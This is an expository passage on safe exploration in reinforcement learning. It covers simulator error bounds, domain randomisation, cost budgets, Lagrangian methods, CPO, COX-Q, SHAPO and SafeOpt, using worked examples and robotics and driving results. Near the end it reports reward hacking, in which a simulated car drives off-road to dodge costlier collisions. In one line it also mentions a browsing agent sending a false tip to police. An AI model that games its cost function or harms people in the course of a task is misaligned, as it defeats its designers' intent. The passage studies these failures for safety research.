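*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) explains why hand-built simulators are hard to extend. Someone has to create each object, liquids and soft materials are difficult to model, and making the images realistic can take months. A world model learns all of this from video, but it can break the laws of mechanics. In one of the report's simulations, an object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another. A hand-built simulator is less likely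 to make this error, but it contains only the hazards that somebody put in.

### How a small error grows

Engineers can check how accurately a simulator predicts the next step. The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, turns that accuracy into a limit on how wrong the simulator can be about a policy's value. It compares the real Markov decision process with the simulated one and assumes that:

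- both have the same states, actions and discount factor, γ
- every reward lies between 0 and 1
- in every state and for every policy, their probabilities for the next state differ by at most δ in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event.

If the rewards are also the same in both, then

|V_real − V_sim| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, a policy can earn at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points. If δ is 0.001, the estimate can be wrong by up to 0.99 × 0.001/0.0001 = 9.9 points. This limit is large because the agent looks about 100 steps ahead, and a wrong transition at any of those steps can make it lose up to 100 points. Errors in the rewards matter much less. If the simulated rewards are also wrong by up to 0.001 per step, the limit rises by only 0.1 points.

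Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the standard proof overestimates how errors add up, because it ignores the fact that a simulation already off course has less left to get wrong. Their own limit is

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)),

or 9.0 points in this example. A policy that is the best possible in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by at most twice as much, or 18 points.

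To prove that the limit cannot be lowered, Lobel and Parr construct two worlds. In one, the agent earns a point at every step forever. In the other, it has a 0.001 chance at each step of moving to a state where it never earns anything again. The largest possible error therefore arises when the real world contains a trap that is missing from the simulator.

Suppose a simulated warehouse leaves out a stairwell, and the real robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling down it at each step. The robot has a 63% chance of falling within 1,000 steps (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) and a 99% chance within 5,000. Yet with a discount factor of 0.99, the simulator overestimates the policy's value by only 9 points out of 100, because rewards more than a few hundred steps away get little weight. With a discount factor of 0.999, the simulator's estimate is 1,000 and the true value is about 500.

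The requirement that δ holds in every state is hard to meet, because a world model trained on careful driving may be wrong about any other kind. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a second version of the lemma, which adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee therefore weakens as the agent learns to behave differently from that earlier policy.

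### Training in many simulators

Engineers rarely know the exact friction of a floor or the strength of a motor. With *domain randomisation*, they train the agent in many simulators with different random values for these quantities, so that it learns a policy that does well on average across them.

Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove that a policy trained with domain randomization can come close to the best real-world performance without any real data. They model the real world as one of the possible simulators, with unknown settings. They also show why the policy benefits from memory. A robot that has just slipped twice can work out that the floor is slippery and take shorter steps, an example of within-episode exploration.

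The guarantee weakens as the engineers' uncertainty grows. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the upper limit on the gap rises as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so going from 10 candidates to 100 makes it 2,000 times as large. As a remedy, the paper studies using stored recordings from the real machine to decide, before training begins, which random values are plausible.

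An agent that does well on average can still exceed a limit on harm. In an example from As and colleagues, every simulator is nearly right and the policy is still unsafe. An agent chooses once between a bold and a cautious action, then stays forever in one of two states. Each step in one state earns a point but also adds one unit of harm, while the other state does neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the harmful state with probability 0.55 and the cautious action with probability 0.50. The trainer's limit on expected harm allows a probability of up to 0.55, so the agent learns the bold action, which earns more. In reality, both probabilities are 0.05 higher, so only the cautious action would have stayed within the limit. An agent that earns more by taking more risk tends to take all the risk the limit allows, which leaves no margin for errors in the simulator.

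### Pessimism about the simulator

SPiDR adds a margin that depends on the situation. At each step, several simulators predict the next state, and the program calculates v, the variance of their predictions. It then trains the agent as if the step had cost

c + λv,

where c is the simulated cost and λ sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose half the simulators predict that a model car will be at 1.8 metres after a sharp turn and half predict 2.2 metres. If they agree about everything else, v is 0.04. With λ at 45, a value that worked on a real car, the turn carries a surcharge of 1.8. If all of them predict 2 metres, there is no surcharge. The agent therefore learns to prefer actions whose results the simulators agree on.

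As and colleagues prove that the expected real-world cost stays under the limit if the penalty is large enough to cover the simulators' true error. But disagreement between simulators is only a rough guide to that error. If every simulator leaves out a stairwell, they all predict a flat floor, so disagreement is low where the error is large. The mathematical argument for using disagreement excludes such cases by assuming that the real world is close to the mix of simulators and that their predictions always vary by some minimum amount.

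The researchers tested the method on the Go1 and on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles. They measured safety on the Go1 by counting the steps in which any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can hit each other. They trained every policy entirely in simulation, then tested it in ten trials on the real robot or five on the real car.

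Policies trained with plain domain randomisation stayed under the ceiling in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. SPiDR stayed under it on both. It also earned more reward on the car, because the other policies drove too fast and often overshot the goal. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling. With RAMU, an earlier method for safe transfer, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. But RAMU had trained in a single simulator with default settings, so the comparison probably makes it look worse than it is.

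Two simpler ways of making the car more cautious failed. In a simulated test, widening the range of random throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still left the policy unsafe. Training with a ceiling of zero left it unsafe on the real car. In another simulated test, the training simulator ignored the forces on the tyres, and only SPiDR, out of four methods, stayed within the limit. So its caution can make up for some things that every training simulator leaves out, perhaps because driving more slowly protects against many dangers.

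SPiDR still needed some real trials to find a good λ. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value on the real machine and lowering it until the cost is close to the ceiling. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, which an engineer has to judge from how good the simulator is. A misjudgement did little harm here because a joint can exceed its limit many times without breaking, but it could be fatal in an environment with traps.

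### Carrying a failure predictor to a new task

An agent can also use practice to learn which actions are dangerous, and then apply that knowledge to a different task. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, let an agent fail freely at a practice task while it trained a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the probability of a later failure. The critic's score for taking action a in state s is

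Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where I(s) is 1 if the agent has already failed in state s and 0 otherwise, E stands for the average, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to a certain fall three steps later scores 0.9³, or 0.73. On the new task, the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. If every action it considers is too risky, it takes the one with the lowest score.

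Early in training, an agent falls soon after almost any action, so a critic trained on all these attempts would rate even careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on recent attempts in which it was already blocking the riskiest actions. They also make the agent try actions just below the threshold for blocking, so that the critic learns where the danger begins.

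They tested the method on three simulated tasks:

- An agent learned to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits, and fell in about 1% of the time.
- A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time while learning, and a robot with the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often.
- A robot hand learned to turn a cube further than it had in practice. It dropped the cube less often than with any other method, but the critic made it too cautious, and the hand did the task better without one.

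Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses on the new task stays within the risk threshold, but they assume that the critic is accurate, that a safe action always exists, and that the practice task includes every state and action in the new task. The last assumption is false for a robot that practised only on flat floors and then works in a building with stairs.

*Safe Planner* (2024) later used such a predictor, trained in simulation, on a real robot arm of a different type without further training. Across three tasks, it cut the average number of collisions from 2.0 to 0.2, from 4.2 to 1.0 and from 2.1 to 1.0. Hand-written scripts controlled the arm's movements, so the predictor only helped choose the steps of a plan, which is easier than controlling every motion.

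A model that predicts danger works better if it keeps learning in the new task. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that agents with a fixed model transferred from another task met their safety limits sooner than agents that started from nothing, but did worse in the end because the dangers were in different places in the two tasks. Agents that continued to train the transferred model kept the early advantage and finished about as well as those that started from nothing. *FOSP* (2024) similarly found that a real robot needed some practice with new obstacles, because a policy trained only on stored data did not adapt well to them. Other engineers keep the simulator-trained policy itself as a cautious fallback.

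### Rare dangers on the road and in the home

World models are especially useful for dangers that are too rare to record often or too harmful to stage. Choromanski and colleagues further trained Veo 2, Google's video-generation model, on recordings of two-armed robots. Given a picture of a scene and the planned movements, the model generates eight seconds of video showing the views from the robot's four cameras. The policy under test uses these images to choose its next movements.

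The researchers compared the simulator's results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The simulator ranked the policies well but underestimated how often they succeeded. To look for dangers, the researchers edited the starting pictures. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. The simulator had revealed real failures without endangering anyone, but a few confirmed examples aren't enough to tell how many others it would miss.

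Waymo built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model that Google DeepMind trained on a wide range of videos. Waymo's model can therefore generate scenes that its cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a flooded street with floating furniture. Waymo's software has driven billions of simulated miles.

Waymo's safety figures cover 271.3 million real miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. This is Waymo's own comparison, but it uses public crash reports that others can check. The comparison doesn't measure how much simulation contributed. The cars also learn from real driving, and Waymo had already driven nearly 200 million miles when it announced the world model in February 2026.

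That April, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio at reduced speed and was swept into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars to change their software (Electrek, 2026). According to the recall notice, the car had detected the flood and continued anyway (Navarro and Clayton, 2026). To learn to turn back, a car needs a simulation of both what a flood looks like and what moving water does to the car, but the flood Waymo had shown in February was stagnant.

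Some other failures involved much more ordinary situations. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in late November the company recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Roadworks are far easier to simulate than an elephant, but engineers still have to choose the right scenes and check that the car responds correctly.

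### Whether a good simulator needs dangerous data

Simulators are meant to prevent real accidents during training, but they may need recordings of real accidents to simulate them accurately. This problem is clearest in world models trained on ordinary driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that such models learn what follows a dangerous moment only from drives that didn't end in a crash, so they struggle to predict how collisions unfold.

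World models for robots are similarly biased toward predicting success. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that adding new examples of failure to the training data reduced a model's over-optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but also made the model rate good actions lower. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that a model can be fairly accurate about how often a policy succeeds and still be wrong about which failures occur and when, so an engineer who relied on it might fix the wrong fault. Failure predictors also need examples of failure to learn from. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026), critics trained only on successes were 26% less accurate at telling success from failure.

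However, the agent doesn't have to cause these failures itself. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* adds videos of real accidents to the training data, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses records of real crashes to build simulated ones. There is no comparable archive of robot failures, but *ProWorld* (2026) generates failures in a hand-built simulator and uses them to train a world model. Such a simulator can predict that a robot will drop a cup without any record of dropped cups, because it calculates the fall from the laws of mechanics.

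A world model may generate failures it has never been shown. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025), a model's robot training used only successful demonstrations, but the model still produced realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target. These failures are mild, though, and a model can produce a realistic video of a failure but mispredict when it would happen.

How much a simulator has to get right also depends on what the agent needs to learn. To teach a robot to stay away from a ledge, a simulator has to put the edge in the right place, but it can end the episode when the robot goes over, without simulating the damage. Srinivasan and colleagues ended every failed attempt this way. A car learning to brake and swerve in the last second before a collision needs a much more accurate simulation of that second.

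Simulation is least able to prepare an agent for dangers that nobody has recorded or thought of. Engineers can find these by running the real machine, but only by letting them happen. If a hazard occurs on average once in 1,000 steps, they need about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it, and it will occur three times on average in that many steps. Simulation therefore can't replace methods that limit the harm of learning in the real world.

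## Limits on the average cost of exploring

Engineers often use a *cost budget* to reduce harm during learning. This is a limit on expected total cost, like those in ActSafe and SPiDR. Because it limits only the average, it suits failures that each do a little damage, such as wear on a robot's joints.

### Putting a price on failures

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process with a cost function and a budget. At every step, the environment returns a cost, c, as well as a reward, r. If d is the budget, the agent's task is to

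maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel by two routes. The short route earns 10 points but runs between crowded shelves, which the robot bumps three times on average. The long route earns 4 points and causes no bumps. With a budget of one bump per delivery on average and γ = 1, the best policy picks the short route at random with probability 1/3 and earns 6 points on average. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy under a budget sometimes has to be random.

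To find such a policy, researchers combine the reward, the cost and the budget in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The *multiplier* λ, which is never negative, is the amount by which each unit of cost lowers L. Suppose the trainer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). So the trainer should pick the policy with the highest return within the budget, which is the original problem.

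Under certain mathematical conditions, the best value is the same if the opponent moves first. The trainer then faces a fixed λ. Since λd is now a constant, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward

r − λc.

In the warehouse, the short route is now worth 10 − 3λ and the long one 4, so they are equally good at λ = 2. The robot always takes the short route when λ is below 2 and always takes the long one when λ is above 2. This threshold is also the number of points by which the average reward would rise if the budget allowed one more bump per delivery.

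A trainer who guesses the penalty will probably set it too low or too high. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle wider than its safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot earned its reward but incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept its costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

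### One round of the algorithm

Lagrangian algorithms therefore adjust the price during training. Each round has three steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the program records the average cost.
2. The program changes the policy slightly to earn more of r − λc.
3. It replaces λ with λ + α(J_C − d), or with 0 if the result is negative. The number α sets how fast the price moves.

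Suppose the warehouse robot starts on the short route, with λ at 0 and α at 0.1. It is two bumps over budget, so λ rises by 0.2 per round and reaches 2 after ten rounds. If the robot then needs five more rounds to unlearn the short route, λ will be at 3 when it switches. On the long route, the robot is one bump under budget, so λ falls by only 0.1 per round. λ takes ten rounds to get back to 2, and during that time the robot gives up reward that the budget would have allowed. Eventually the robot returns to the short route and the cycle starts again.

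*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes these swings to the multiplier being a running total of how far past costs exceeded the limit. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. Proofs that the method eventually works also rely on the multiplier changing more slowly than the policy, so the agent may use many policies that exceed the limit before the multiplier takes full effect.

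The running total also determines how far the agent exceeds its budget. If λ never hits zero, the excess summed over all rounds equals the total change in λ divided by α. In the warehouse, λ has to rise from 0 to about 2, so the total excess is about 2/0.1 = 20. With 100 deliveries per round, that is about 2,000 bumps over budget. Doubling α would halve this excess but double λ's overshoot.

Starting with a high multiplier λ keeps the agent from exceeding the cost limit early in training, but Achiam and colleagues found that a starting value of 1,000 could greatly reduce the reward. A high starting value might not keep the agent safe later, either. In one of their experiments, a robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates. Its cost then rose faster than the multiplier could increase to correct it.

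Stooke and colleagues make the multiplier respond sooner by adding two terms to the running total. One is proportional to the amount by which the cost currently exceeds the limit, and the other to how fast the cost is changing. With a weight of 1 on the first term, the warehouse robot's two excess bumps add 2 to the multiplier in the first round. On a simulated task with a cost limit of 200, the standard method's cost swung up and down throughout training. The new terms damped the swings and greatly reduced the violations.

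### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues had already tried to remove the delay in another way. Their algorithm, *constrained policy optimisation* (CPO), computes the multiplier from scratch at every update. It uses data from the current policy to predict how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then makes the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget.

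The new policy also has to stay close to the old one, because the data come only from states that the old policy visits. The program measures the difference between their action probabilities by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* and keeps its average below a limit, δ. If the program predicts that no policy within this limit will meet the budget, it ignores the reward and makes the change that reduces the cost fastest.

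Achiam and colleagues prove that after each update that meets the predicted budget, the true expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε depends on the new policy. It is the most that taking one action from the new policy, and then going back to the old one, would change the expected future cost in any state.

This guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. In the experiments, γ was 0.995 and δ was 0.01, which makes the second term about 5,600ε. If ε is 0.01, the guarantee allows the cost to exceed the budget by 56, and the budgets ranged from 0.1 to 10. If a step can cost at most 1, no policy's discounted cost can exceed 200, so the guarantee adds nothing once ε is above about 0.036. It also covers only each policy's average cost, and it assumes exact values that a real program has to estimate. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi,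 Shen and Sui, lists CPO as having no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training.

CPO did better in practice than its guarantee suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on running in a circle and collecting apples while avoiding bombs. It kept costs close to the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method usually met the limit only by the end. They usually added the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, as a safety margin against approximation errors. CPO is more complicated than the Lagrangian method, however. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian algorithms later did as well or better on a larger set of tasks.

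### Three costs to limit

A trainer who wants safe exploration might mean any of three things:

- The *final policy* should stay within the budget.
- *Every policy* the agent uses during training should stay within the budget.
- The *total cost* of all the training should be low.

An agent can do well on one measure of cost and badly on another. With a budget of 1 per episode, suppose one agent incurs a cost of 10 per episode for 100 episodes and 0.5 per episode for the next 900. Its final policy is within the budget, but it exceeds the budget in each of the first 100 episodes, and its total cost is 1,450. A slower agent incurs a cost of only 0.9 per episode but needs 10,000 episodes to learn the same task, so its total cost is 9,000 even though it never exceeds the budget.

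The basic constrained problem applies the cost limit only to the final policy. Stooke and colleagues add that every earlier policy should ideally meet the limit too. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) treats a low total cost as the main aim of safe exploration, along with learning a good policy. But as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) points out, many comparisons of algorithms report only the return and cost of the final policy. An algorithm could do well in such a comparison however often it failed during training.

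### Rare disasters

An average cost limit of 1 per episode allows both a policy that incurs a cost of 1 every time and a policy that incurs 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the hundredth. The trainer may not care which policy the robot uses if a unit of cost is a scratch on a shelf, but the difference matters a great deal if a cost of 100 means that a shelf fell on someone.

Limiting the average cost also limits how often disasters can happen. Since costs are never negative, a policy that keeps its average cost at or below 1 can have a cost of 100 or more in at most 1% of episodes, and a million or more in at most one in a million. A trainer could therefore make a catastrophe rare by assigning it a very high cost. But the program estimates the average from experience, so the estimate will leave out a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, like the rare million-dollar failure in the earlier example.

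Wachi and colleagues describe several stricter limits. One caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. An agent can meet this limit by keeping the expected number of unsafe steps under the same cap, because that number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step. Another requires every episode, not just the average one, to stay within the budget. The agent can do this by tracking how much of the budget is left. For example, a robot with a budget of five bumps becomes more careful after the fourth. Limits on every step are stricter still and usually require a mechanism that blocks individual actions. Stricter limits generally reduce the reward.

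A trainer can also limit the *conditional value at risk*, which is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the policy with one disaster in a hundred episodes, this average is 20 over the worst 5% of episodes and 100 over the worst 1%. For the policy that costs 1 every time, both averages are 1, so a limit of 1 on either rules out the first policy and allows the second. The drawback is that the estimate is based on less data, since only ten episodes in a batch of 1,000 belong to the worst 1%.

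### Safety Gym and its successors

Researchers needed common tasks to compare these methods. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) provided some, which As and colleagues later used to test ActSafe. OpenAI's example of safe exploration was a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected agents to train increasingly in the real world, because human interaction with AI, for example, is hard to simulate. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the safe exploration problem.

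In a typical task, a small robot must reach a goal while keeping out of hazardous areas, or press the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. Researchers record the average return and cost per episode, as well as the *cost rate*, which is the total cost accumulated during training divided by the number of steps. A rate of 0.01 over 10 million steps means a total cost of 100,000, even if the final policy is perfectly safe.

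*Safety Gymnasium* later added tasks with several agents and tasks for agents that use camera images, along with a library of 16 algorithms. *GUARD* (2023) is another benchmark that builds on Safety Gym. These benchmarks can measure how often an algorithm fails, but not whether a trainer could tolerate those failures on a real machine.

### COX-Q

Most methods with a cost budget learn only from experience the current policy has just collected. *Off-policy* methods also reuse older experience, so they need fewer trials. But they often explore with a different policy from the one they are learning, so a limit on the learned policy's cost doesn't limit the cost of exploring. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm called COX-Q.

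A COX-Q agent explores by shifting its actions towards those that might bring more reward according to optimistic estimates. The program limits the size of the shift to keep the expected future cost within a budget. If the budget is 10, the expected cost is 8, and each unit of shift would add 0.5, the agent can shift by at most (10 − 8)/0.5 = 4 units. If the expected cost is already over the budget, the agent may shift only in directions that its estimates suggest will neither raise the cost nor lower the reward.

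On four simulated robots with speed limits, COX-Q kept the cost of training near or below the cost limit most of the time, while other methods exceeded it on one or more robots. On five *Safety Gymnasium* tasks with a cost limit of 10, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other methods, and its cost ended below the limit. Early in training, however, its cost exceeded the limit because its estimates of future cost were too low.

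Li and colleagues attribute this to *sparse* costs, meaning that most steps cost nothing. An agent that has rarely hit an obstacle has little evidence about where collisions happen. Training also favours actions whose estimated cost is too low. If several actions each have a true cost of 5 but their estimates range from 3 to 7, the agent will tend to choose the one estimated at 3. It discovers the error only by taking that action and incurring the cost. Removing the limits on exploration made little difference in these tasks, so Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated costs were the main problem. A cost budget is therefore least reliable at the start of training, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous.

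COX-Q also accounts for the spread of possible costs. In the *Safety Gymnasium* tasks, it predicts 32 levels between the lowest and highest likely costs and trains the agent on the higher half. This makes the agent more cautious, but the method can miss very rare disasters because the highest level is the cost that about 98.4% of outcomes don't exceed. For example, if a policy has a cost of 100 in one of every hundred episodes and zero in the rest, all 32 levels would be zero at the start of an episode, even with perfect predictions.

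The hardest test was simulated driving, with three tasks: overtaking, turning at a crossroads without traffic lights, and turning at a T-junction without them. Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps per task and then drove 2,000 test episodes. These are the totals for the three tasks:

| | Crashes and off-road driving in training | Crashes, off-road driving and serious rule violations in 6,000 tests | Tests that ran out of time |
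|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method with the terms from Stooke and colleagues | 14,179 | 933 | 0 |
| ORAC, which explores optimistically without a limit on training cost | 10,641 | 152 | 985 |
| CAL, which uses deliberately high cost estimates | 3,958 | 253 | 19 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 138 | 5 |

COX-Q produced the safest final policies, but CAL had fewer failures during training on all three tasks. The better choice depends on whether failures during training matter. Li and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per task, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

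None of the methods came close to the budget. Each failure had a cost of 10 and the budget was 0.01 per episode, which allows about one failure in 1,000 drives. COX-Q failed in about 23 of every 1,000. Li and colleagues deliberately set the budget near zero so that the agent would always try to reduce its cost. Even so, more than 4,500 failures in training is far from OpenAI's example of a car that learns without accidents, so methods like these still need a simulator for driving.

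### SHAPO

SHAPO, a method from Mani and colleagues, changes how the agent learns from rare events. Before each update, the program finds a slightly different policy that it estimates to be worse. It works out how to improve that policy and applies the same change to the current one. Mani and colleagues interpret this as preparing for the possibility that the current policy is worse than estimated.

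The effect appears in a simplified case where the agent draws its actions from a bell curve. With the settings used for illustration, a bad result from an action three standard deviations from the average changes the policy about 30% more than usual, while a good result from the same action changes it about 24% less. The agent therefore gives up a rare dangerous action quickly and is slow to adopt a rare promising one.

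Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing algorithms, including CPO. They tested it on two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 10 and on two simulated walking robots, for which every fall counted as a failure. Averaged over five training runs, it improved safety, reward or both on every task. Applying a similar adjustment only to the network that estimates future results did not make exploration safer and could make it less safe. On one Safety Gym task, SHAPO lengthened training from 85 to 100 minutes.

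SHAPO also reduced the cost of the four-legged robot's worst episodes, lowering the 95th percentile, the cost that only 5% of episodes exceed. For the two-legged robot, the 95th percentile stayed near 1, so at least about one episode in 20 still ended in a fall. SHAPO makes such failures rarer but doesn't guarantee a limit on them. Mani and colleagues chose its settings by trying several values, and on a real robot the falls in those trial runs would add to the total cost.

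### Writing down the cost function

A cost budget works only if someone has already defined what counts as a failure and assigned a cost to each kind. Mistakes in these definitions or costs can teach the agent to do harm. When Li and colleagues gave collisions a higher cost than lesser violations, the car learned to drive off the road instead of avoiding collisions, because leaving the road had a lower cost. This is *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. They got the best results by giving every kind of failure the same cost.

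If every failure has the same cost, the agent has no incentive to swap one kind for another, but a scraped kerb counts as much as a collision with a pedestrian. In a constrained Markov decision process, the trainer can instead give each kind of failure its own budget. A car that drove off the road to avoid collisions would then use up its off-road budget. The trainer would have to decide how many off-road trips and collisions to allow, but not how many off-road trips are as bad as one collision.

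More detailed cost functions are not always better. Li and colleagues also tried adding a cost when the car got close to a collision, to give it a warning before a crash. This sped up early learning but led to worse final policies, possibly because the warnings covered only certain kinds of accident.

Separating cost from reward makes the designer's job easier. Deciding that a robot may bump a shelf once per delivery is simpler than working out how many points it should lose for each bump. Wachi and colleagues also describe methods that accept rules in formal logic or ordinary language instead of numbers.

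But none of this helps with a harm that nobody thought to include. If the trainers of a web-browsing agent had counted only deleted files and unauthorised purchases as costs, the limit would not have covered a false tip to the police.

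## Ruling out unsafe steps during learning

A cost budget limits only the average harm, which isn't enough when a single failure could kill someone or destroy the machine. In such cases, the trainer wants every step of learning to be safe.

Suppose f(x) measures how well a choice x turns out, and the threshold h is the danger line. The agent makes a series of choices x₁, x₂, and so on, and safety at every step means that

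f(x_t) ≥ h for every t.

Because measurements are noisy, most methods guarantee safety only with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This probability covers the whole run, so with δ = 0.01, at least 99% of runs contain no unsafe step. Limiting the risk to 1% at each step would be a far weaker guarantee, because the risk adds up over many steps.

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent will avoid unsafe steps while learning without some prior knowledge of the results of the agent's choices. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) point out in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* that an agent without such knowledge has no safe place to start. The agent needs at least one choice that is known to be safe, and a reason to expect similar choices to have similar results.

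### Growing a safe set

Sui and colleagues use these two pieces of knowledge in an algorithm called *SafeOpt*. It keeps a *safe set* of choices already classified as safe and tries only those. Each result may let it add more choices to the set.

Suppose an engineer is tuning one setting of a robot's controller. At setting 0, performance is at least 2 above the minimum safe level, and it can change by at most 4 per unit of the setting. At a distance d from 0, performance is therefore at least 2 − 4d above the minimum. This margin is zero or more when d is at most 0.5, so every setting from −0.5 to 0.5 is safe to try next.

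In general, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if the set already contains some x with

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is a cautious estimate of f(x), L is the highest possible rate of change and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two settings. If the robot tries 0.5 and performs at least 3 above the line, the safe set grows by 3/4 = 0.75, to 1.25. If it performs only 0.4 above the line, the set grows by 0.1. The steps get smaller as the robot approaches danger.

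The cautious estimate comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts f at every setting and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. SafeOpt tries the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or whose results might enlarge the safe set. A simpler version, which always tried the most promising safe setting, sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set and so never reached the better ones beyond them.

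Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and gets close to the best setting it can safely reach. This may not be the best setting overall. For example, if performance is below the safety threshold for settings between 2 and 3 but excellent at 4, SafeOpt will never reach 4 from a setting below 2, because it would have to approve the unsafe settings on the way.

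SafeOpt was tested on recorded data, so its mistakes hurt nobody. In one test, it recommended films to people who had already rated them, and any film the person had rated below the overall average counted as unsafe. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back* and *Stargate*. A standard algorithm with no safe set recommended a film the user disliked by its fourth suggestion. In the other test, the algorithms chose electrical stimulation for rats with spinal injuries, where a bad choice can be painful. The standard algorithm soon made an unsafe choice, while SafeOpt safely explored a large share of the options.

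*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) later applied the method to the controllers of small four-rotor flying robots. Berkenkamp (2016) extended it to handle several safety limits at once.

### When the assumptions are wrong

If the engineer assumes a rate of change of 4 and the true rate is 8, performance at setting 0.5 could be 2 − 8 × 0.5 = −2, well below the danger line. Only settings within 0.25 are safe, but SafeOpt would still approve 0.5, and the engineer might not discover the mistake until the robot crashed.

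The engineer can't safely measure the rate of change first because, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the trials needed to estimate it must already be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, a 2025 follow-up, suggests getting a limit on the rate from physics or an accurate simulator.

SafeOpt also needs a limit on how complicated f is, which determines how wide the margin around each prediction has to be. Fiedler and colleagues argue that nobody can currently derive this limit from what is realistically known about f. As far as they know, every earlier implementation used a rule of thumb instead, such as a margin of two standard deviations. Using a rule of thumb invalidates the safety guarantee.

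They measured the effect on 100 artificial functions, with 10,000 runs on each. The true complexity was 10.

| | Runs with an unsafe trial | The same, on the worst function | Runs that never started exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% |
| Assumed complexity 2.5 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% |
| Assumed complexity 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% |
| Assumed complexity 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% |
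| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% |

Setting the limit too low causes accidents, but an engineer can't solve this by being very cautious, because too high a limit often prevents the algorithm from exploring at all. The average also doesn't show how bad a particular case can be.

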